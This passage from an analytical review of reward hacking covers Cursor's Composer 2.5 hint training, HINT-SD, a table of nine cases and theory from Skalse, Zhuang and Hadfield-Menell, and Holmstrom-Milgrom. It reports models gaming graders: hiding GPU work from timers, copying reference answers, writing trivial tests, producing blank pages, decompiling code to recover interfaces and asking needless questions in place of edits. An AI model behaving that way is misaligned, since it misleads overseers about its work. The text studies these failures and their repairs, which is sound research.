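Many corrections could explain the same choices, so the method restricts them. If the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, the correction should stay near zero for both attempts. If it ranks a pair wrongly, the correction should stay near zero for the better attempt, so that the method mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. This suits reward functions that give exploits too much reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe this flaw accounts for most of the cases that Krakovna and her co-authors described. The method relaxes both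 restrictions over time in case that belief is wrong for a particular task.

The paper gives the example of a traffic system rewarded for average speed, which might keep cars from joining a motorway. Suppose blocking the entrance earns 6, letting cars join earns 5, and a person prefers the second. The method uses the Bradley-Terry model, here in a form based on differences:

probability of preferring the open entrance = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward with open entrance − reward with blocked entrance))

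The original rewards give this choice a probability of 27%. A correction of −3 to the steps that block the entrance raises the probability to 88%. The person judged only complete attempts, so the method has to infer from many comparisons which steps to correct.

On benchmarks designed to produce reward hacking, the method matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. But the benchmarks were control problems, not language tasks, and the researchers simulated the human choices from the true reward, so the choices contained only random errors, not systematic ones. People who grade programs can be misled systematically, as the students in the programming experiment were, and a correction fitted to their choices could increase the reward for convincing but faulty code.

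### Corrective hints in Composer 2.5

A step score marks an action as bad but doesn't show the policy what to do instead. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes feedback that both identifies the bad action and shows what to do instead, which the company used to train the model it released in May 2026. Cursor was concerned about small faults in very long attempts. If one tool call out of hundreds is invalid, the final reward hardly changes, so training does little to remove the fault.

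Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of which tools are available, just before the message where the fault occurred. The model then calculates the probability of each possible continuation with the hint in its context. Training moves the model's probabilities for that message without the hint towards those it had with the hint. The same model acts as both teacher and student, and the only difference is that the teacher receives the hint.

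Suppose the model chooses a missing tool 60% of the time without a hint and 5% of the time with one, and otherwise chooses a valid one. Training moves the rate without the hint from 60% towards 5%. It affects the rest of the attempt only through the final reward, which Cursor keeps.

A policy can't farm hints as it can farm step bonuses, because a hint adds nothing to its total reward, however often it repeats an error. But the policy learns whatever the hint recommends, even if the recommendation is mistaken. Cursor applied the method to coding style and the model's communication as well as to plain errors. The right hint about a missing tool is a matter of fact, but a hint about style reflects somebody's taste. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, training also rewarded brief and elegant output, so the final reward depended partly on taste too.

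Hints did not prevent reward hacking in the same training run. Cursor had created 25 times as many artificial tasks for this version of Composer as for the previous one. In one type of task, an agent removed a feature from a working project, and Composer had to rewrite it and pass the original tests. In one case, Composer found a leftover file from a type checker, a tool that records what kinds of data each function accepts. It worked out the file's format and recovered the deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the form in which Java programs run, to reconstruct the interface of an outside library.

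Cursor classifies both as reward hacking. The first resembles the searches for deleted fixes in project histories. But a resourceful programmer might also do either, and a function's signature shows how to call the function, not how it works. If the tests required an exact name that the task description omitted, looking for that name would have been a reasonable response to a faulty task.

Cursor's post doesn't compare hacking with and without hints. Its example hint corrects an error that the software had already reported, but a successful exploit produces no error message. Hints about bad edits also wouldn't help when the policy avoids making edits. An earlier Composer exploited the same weakness in Cursor's live training by asking needless questions instead of editing.

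### Hints compared with a final score

Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-SD*, tested a similar method against several alternatives. After each failed attempt, the model reviews the complete record, picks up to three steps that contributed to the failure and writes a correction for each. Training then treats each correction as a hint at that step. For every token, it reduces the difference between the probabilities without the hint (p) and with it (q):

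difference = sum over all possible tokens of p × log(p / q)

In the tool example above, if each tool is one token, the difference is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.95), or about 1.15. If training reduces the probability of choosing the missing tool from 60% to 10%, the difference falls to about 0.02.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks. BFCL v3 requires sequences of function calls, and AppWorld requires work across simulated apps. The table gives the average success rate over four attempts at each task.

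| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| Final score only (GRPO) | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Scores and hints for every turn | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| Feedback applied to the whole failed attempt | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Hint at the first faulty step | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| Hints at up to three faulty steps | 41.9% | 18.5% |

On BFCL v3, training with feedback on every turn did worse than training with the final score alone, and on AppWorld the two did about the same. Each training step also took more than twice as long as with selected hints. Yeo and colleagues attribute the weak results to unnecessary corrections of steps that were already sound, and to errors whose effects appear only several turns later. In a separate test without training, giving the model feedback at the start of the task raised its success rate on BFCL v3 by 2.7 percentage points, while giving it the same feedback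 just before the faulty step raised it by 8.7 points.

Better hints also raised success on BFCL v3, which reached 48.6% when a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote them. When GPT-5.4-mini independently identified the faulty steps in failed attempts, it chose exactly the same step as the trained model 85.4% of the time for errors that the software had reported, but only 57.4% of the time for reasoning errors. Faults in design or code quality rarely trigger an error message, so hints about them may be harder to attach to the right step.

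The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the timing of feedback, because the hints also contain written corrections that a final score lacks. The experiment also doesn't measure hacking. Both benchmarks check the results automatically, and the method reviews only failed attempts, so an attempt that passed by using a trick would receive no hint. The model also writes its hints after seeing how the attempt turned out, which MONA's rule for approval excludes. If the final score were flawed, such hints could teach the policy to exploit the flaw.

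No published experiment appears to compare hacking under mid-task and final-only feedback on software whose quality is a matter of judgement. *Kevin* compared training with and without feedback between drafts, but measured only the correctness and speed of the kernels. A direct test could train two copies of one policy on the same web design tasks, with the same final judge and computing budget, and give feedback on each step to only one of them. People or a reference judge not involved in either run would then need to use the finished pages and count how many scored highly without working properly.

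## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the nine cases. "Trained" means reinforcement learning or another optimiser made the hack more common. "Self-reported" means a company is describing work on its own product.

| Case | Grader | What the grader missed | What the model did | How people noticed | Repair that worked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Hand-written scores, tests, raters | Whether the task was done | Circled for points, deleted the answer file | Watching the behaviour | At best, one fix per loophole | Trained or evolved |
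| GPU code | Timer and correctness check | Work on other streams, which kernel did the work | Hid work, copied the reference | Reading the code, complaints from outside users | Fuller timing, checks on which kernels ran | Trained, some by search alone |
| Large programs | Visible tests | Combined features, where a fix came from | Left features disconnected, looked up fixes | Held-out tests, records of commands | Monitoring whole attempts (for look-ups) | Features: mostly misjudgement. Look-ups: trained, self-reported |
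| Open-ended answers | Model judge with a rubric | Half-met criteria, qualities outside the rubric | Wrote longer answers with more false claims | Reference panel, with and without the rubric | Stronger judge (for half-met criteria) | Trained |
| Web interfaces | Compiler or static judge | Whether the page works | Produced blank pages, padded its code | Viewing pages, separate test scores | Judge that reads the code for intent, interactive judge | Trained, padding self-reported |
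| Human graders | Students, with two easy tests standing in for them in training | Failures on harder inputs | Wrote wrong programs that passed easy tests | Full test suites | Training on all the tests | Trained, one small model |
| Coding assistant | Users' reactions | Broken tool calls, edits never made | Broke calls, asked needless questions | Company monitoring (for the questions) | Penalty for broken calls, revised reward | Trained, self-reported |
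| Anthropic's design experiment | Model evaluator | Faults in features it hadn't explored | Left some features not working | An engineer read logs and used the programs | Stricter instructions, in part | Misjudgement, self-reported |
| Feedback on each step | Tests that the policy wrote | How little the tests covered | Wrote one trivial test ten times | Held-out tests | MONA's approval of each step | Trained, artificial task |

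In every case, people found the problem by looking at something other than the training score. This is partly true by definition, since a hack scores well, but it also means that a developer who tracks only the score will miss all of these failures.

### When a proxy can't be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if two policies exist, A and B, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

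proxy value of A > proxy value of B, but true value of A < true value of B

A policy's value is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy value never lowers the true value.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen, but it is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, because it never ranks a worse choice above a better one.

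As a rule of thumb, everything the proxy omits must matter no more, combined, than any single thing it includes. This is hard for a rubric to satisfy. If a rubric has twenty equally weighted criteria, the qualities it omits must together matter no more than one criterion. Otherwise, a policy can raise its score by meeting one more criterion while neglecting all of those qualities.

Allowing random policies makes safety even harder to achieve. Suppose the robot cleans the attic with 60% probability and does nothing else. Under the two-room proxy, this policy earns 0.6, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0. Their true values are 0.6 and 1, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

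The paper's main theorem generalises this. Across all policies that can act at random, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

In the simplest version of the proof, a policy can toss a weighted coin at the start and then behave like either the best policy or the worst. Every other policy has the same value as some mixture of these two. Suppose a policy's proxy value equals that of a mixture that picks the best policy 60% of the time, while its true value equals that of a 40% mixture. A 50% mixture then has a lower proxy value than that policy but a higher true value, so the rewards are hackable. To avoid this, each policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, which makes their rankings identical.

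The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It still holds when we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy value. With a finite list of policies, there is always a proxy that is unhackable without copying the true ranking, but it may simplify that ranking very little. In the paper's smallest example, which has four policies, a proxy can treat one pair as equal but must keep every other distinction.

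The result establishes only that a badly ranked pair exists. Training may never reach that pair, or the difference in true value may be tiny. The definition also counts pairs that pose no practical danger. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that could solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Solving climate change would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one, but training on dishes would be very unlikely to discover how to do it. They conclude that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

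*The Verification Horizon* cites this paper when it calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation, a stronger claim than the theorem supports. It also appeals to Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial question about what programs do. That limit concerns checking every possible program, and it doesn't prevent a grader from checking a particular settings page well enough for training.

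### When a proxy leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) add the assumption that the things people care about compete for limited resources, which makes harm much more likely. In their model, people want more of several attributes, but the proxy rewards only some of them. If optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum, because any resources still supporting it could move to a rewarded attribute and raise the score.

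In an invented example of such a run, a policy has 12 units of effort to divide among a program's speed, looks and maintainability. Each attribute's value is the square root of the effort put into it, so returns diminish. The score includes only speed and looks.

| Stage | Speed effort | Looks effort | Maintainability effort | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
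| Spare effort used | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Some effort moved | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| All effort moved | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At first the policy uses spare effort, and the score and the true value rise together. Once that runs out, the policy can raise the score only by taking effort from maintainability, and the true value falls. A developer who checked the program only in the early stage would conclude that the score was a good measure of the true value.

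The final program is still better than the first draft because neglect can reduce the value of maintainability to zero here, but no lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a missing attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm, optimisation eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. This requires that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the overall outcome stays both feasible and acceptable. That condition holds if attributes have diminishing returns and every improvement uses a non-negligible amount of resources.

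Rewarding an intermediate step can cause severe harm, as omission can. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a proxy gives a large reward for the final goal and a small one for a step towards it. After reaching the goal, the agent must go a long time without reward, so it gets more reward on average by staying at the intermediate step.

### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how changing the proxy during optimisation can help. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value people gain from a little more of it, relative to the resources it takes:

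sensitivity = (gain in value per unit of the attribute) / (resources used per unit of the attribute)

If the proxy always rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small gains in the proxy are also gains in true value. Suppose the program above has received 6 units of effort on speed, 4 on looks and 2 on maintainability, for a value of 5.86. An extra unit would add the most value on maintainability and the least on speed, so the developer drops speed from the score and adds maintainability. Moving one unit from speed to maintainability raises the value to 5.97, and moving a second raises it to the maximum of 6.

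The developer then has to stop or change the score again. Otherwise, the policy would keep taking effort from speed until speed got none, and the value would fall back to 4.90. The guarantee therefore holds only if the developer updates the score quickly relative to the pace of optimisation. The agent must also be efficient, meaning that it reduces a missing attribute only to improve a rewarded one. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that might wreck maintainability for a negligible gain in speed, and the safest choice in the model is to switch such an agent off immediately.

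Another remedy is to hold the missing attributes constant, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. In software, a rule against changing unrelated files is a rough equivalent. But the developer has to know what to protect. In the model, updating similarly depends on people being able to observe the current state and knowing what they value most in it. Several of the nine graders failed because they lacked this information.

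### The older economic version

Economists had studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its leading example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which may draw teachers' effort away from encouraging curiosity and teaching creative thinking and writing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this work to the design of rewards for AI.

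When measurement is exact, their formula for the best bonus reduces to:

best bonus = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × amount displaced)

Suppose an extra hour of test practice is worth 10 to a school but displaces 0.8 hours of other teaching, worth 15 an hour. The school would lose 12 to gain 10, so it shouldn't pay a bonus for test practice. Similarly, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. If attention to detail is essential, a fixed fee with no bonus is best, even for a builder who doesn't mind financial risk.

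Fixed pay works in this model because people do some work without a bonus. Reinforcement learning has no direct equivalent of fixed pay, because a policy trained with GRPO learns nothing when every attempt earns the same reward. But the policy starts with habits from earlier training, such as writing thorough tests, and limited training preserves more of them. Stopping a run early is therefore the closest equivalent to weakening a bonus.

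Holmstrom and Milgrom treat restrictions as another substitute for bonuses. An employer who can't measure important work may limit what else employees do in working hours, much as a developer cuts off internet access when the tests can't show where a fix came from. They also mention outright cheating by a South Carolina teacher, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own performance rating.

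### How well the theory fits

The rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues is the closest match to the model of missing attributes. Completeness, which the rubrics rewarded heavily, rose while conciseness, relevance and factual correctness fell. Even in its best run, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original when they were judged without a rubric. However, the neglected qualities were still well above their minimum when training ended. Mahmoud and colleagues also present their explanation as a correlation, and they trained each configuration only once.

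Other results fit less well. Training a model only on the appearance of its web pages also raised the pages' scores on interaction tests, because more of them built successfully. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for cases like this, where work on one task helps with another, and recommend a larger bonus in those cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a fixed limit on resources, whereas training can make a policy more capable and so raise the limit. That may be why Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between scores on visible and held-out tests in stronger models.

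Adding a criterion helped when it covered something the reward had ignored. Rewarding the share of GPU time spent in new kernels reduced trivial optimisation, and a judge that checked whether the code met the request stopped blank applications. In other cases, one failure replaced another. Scoring only interactions produced plain pages, and putting more weight on error-free websites tended to reduce the share that passed interactive checks. Tests of combined features narrowed the gap for one database but widened it for a C compiler.

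Better observation mattered more where the criterion already existed. The Qwen Team's checklist for web pages had more items on function than on anything else, but the static judge could not check whether a button worked. Mahmoud and colleagues greatly reduced wrongly awarded credit by changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed. For kernels, speed was the right criterion, but the timer had to wait for every stream to measure it correctly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can't explain these failures because it assumes that the score measures the rewarded attributes accurately. Skalse and colleagues' definition covers them because it treats the proxy as whatever reward the policy actually receives.

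Criteria and observation can also fail together. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes an auditing model that compares each attempt's reward with its outcome and examines the cases where they disagree. The auditor found plausible interfaces that scored well despite faulty controls or submitted data. It could identify these faults because it had the complete record of each attempt, including what the user had submitted. The team then rewrote the criteria to require usable controls and correct submissions.

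### Behaviour and appearance

Policies hack both graders that examine appearance and graders that examine behaviour, but in different ways. When a judge reads text or looks at screenshots, policies tend to add whatever looks good, such as extra claims or elaborate code. When a grader runs the program, padding helps less, and policies write special cases for known tests, copy solutions or hide work from the timer. Human graders fall between the two, since the students could run programs but mostly tried easy inputs.

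In their survey, Wang and colleagues sort hacks into four levels by what they exploit: surface features such as length, shortcuts that imitate sound reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, and the environment, such as its tests and logs. They argue that policies move up these levels as they become more capable. The cases offer mixed support. GenProg deleted the file of correct answers, a hack at the top level, through random changes to code and without any understanding of tests, which suggests that easy access to the environment can matter as much as ability.

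### Fixed and changing graders

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so the grader has to develop alongside the policy. The team updated its monitor for coding agents in this way, but it only compared using a monitor with an updated list of shortcuts to using no monitor. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much updating helped, since a fixed list might have achieved much of the same improvement. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a grader that adapt to each other may end up with the same blind spots.

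*Reward Engine* (2026) instead tests a reward against counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles all the earlier cases correctly, and then freezes it. *When Interfaces Speak* also revises its rewards between runs, and trains a new policy from the same starting point each time. Freezing a reward keeps scores comparable throughout a run, but it can't be corrected during the run if a hack appears only after thousands of attempts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result favours updating the reward, provided the updates are timely and correct.

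### Control over what gets graded

In some cases the policy could change the evidence as well as the work. Composer made tool calls that Cursor left out of the training data, and the test-writing policy chose the tests for its own program. Some kernels replaced the timing function. The policy couldn't change the evidence when students graded programs. It could make its code confusing, but it couldn't choose which programs the students graded or remove the students' tests.

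Adding criteria for the finished work does little against this kind of hack. The repairs instead took control of the evidence away from the policy. Cursor counted broken calls as failures, kernel researchers ran the candidate before the reference answer was in memory, and MONA stopped later rewards from influencing how the policy wrote its tests. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward that accounted for the effects of tampering could in principle rule out all of it. But someone has to notice those effects first, which is difficult when the policy also controls the record.
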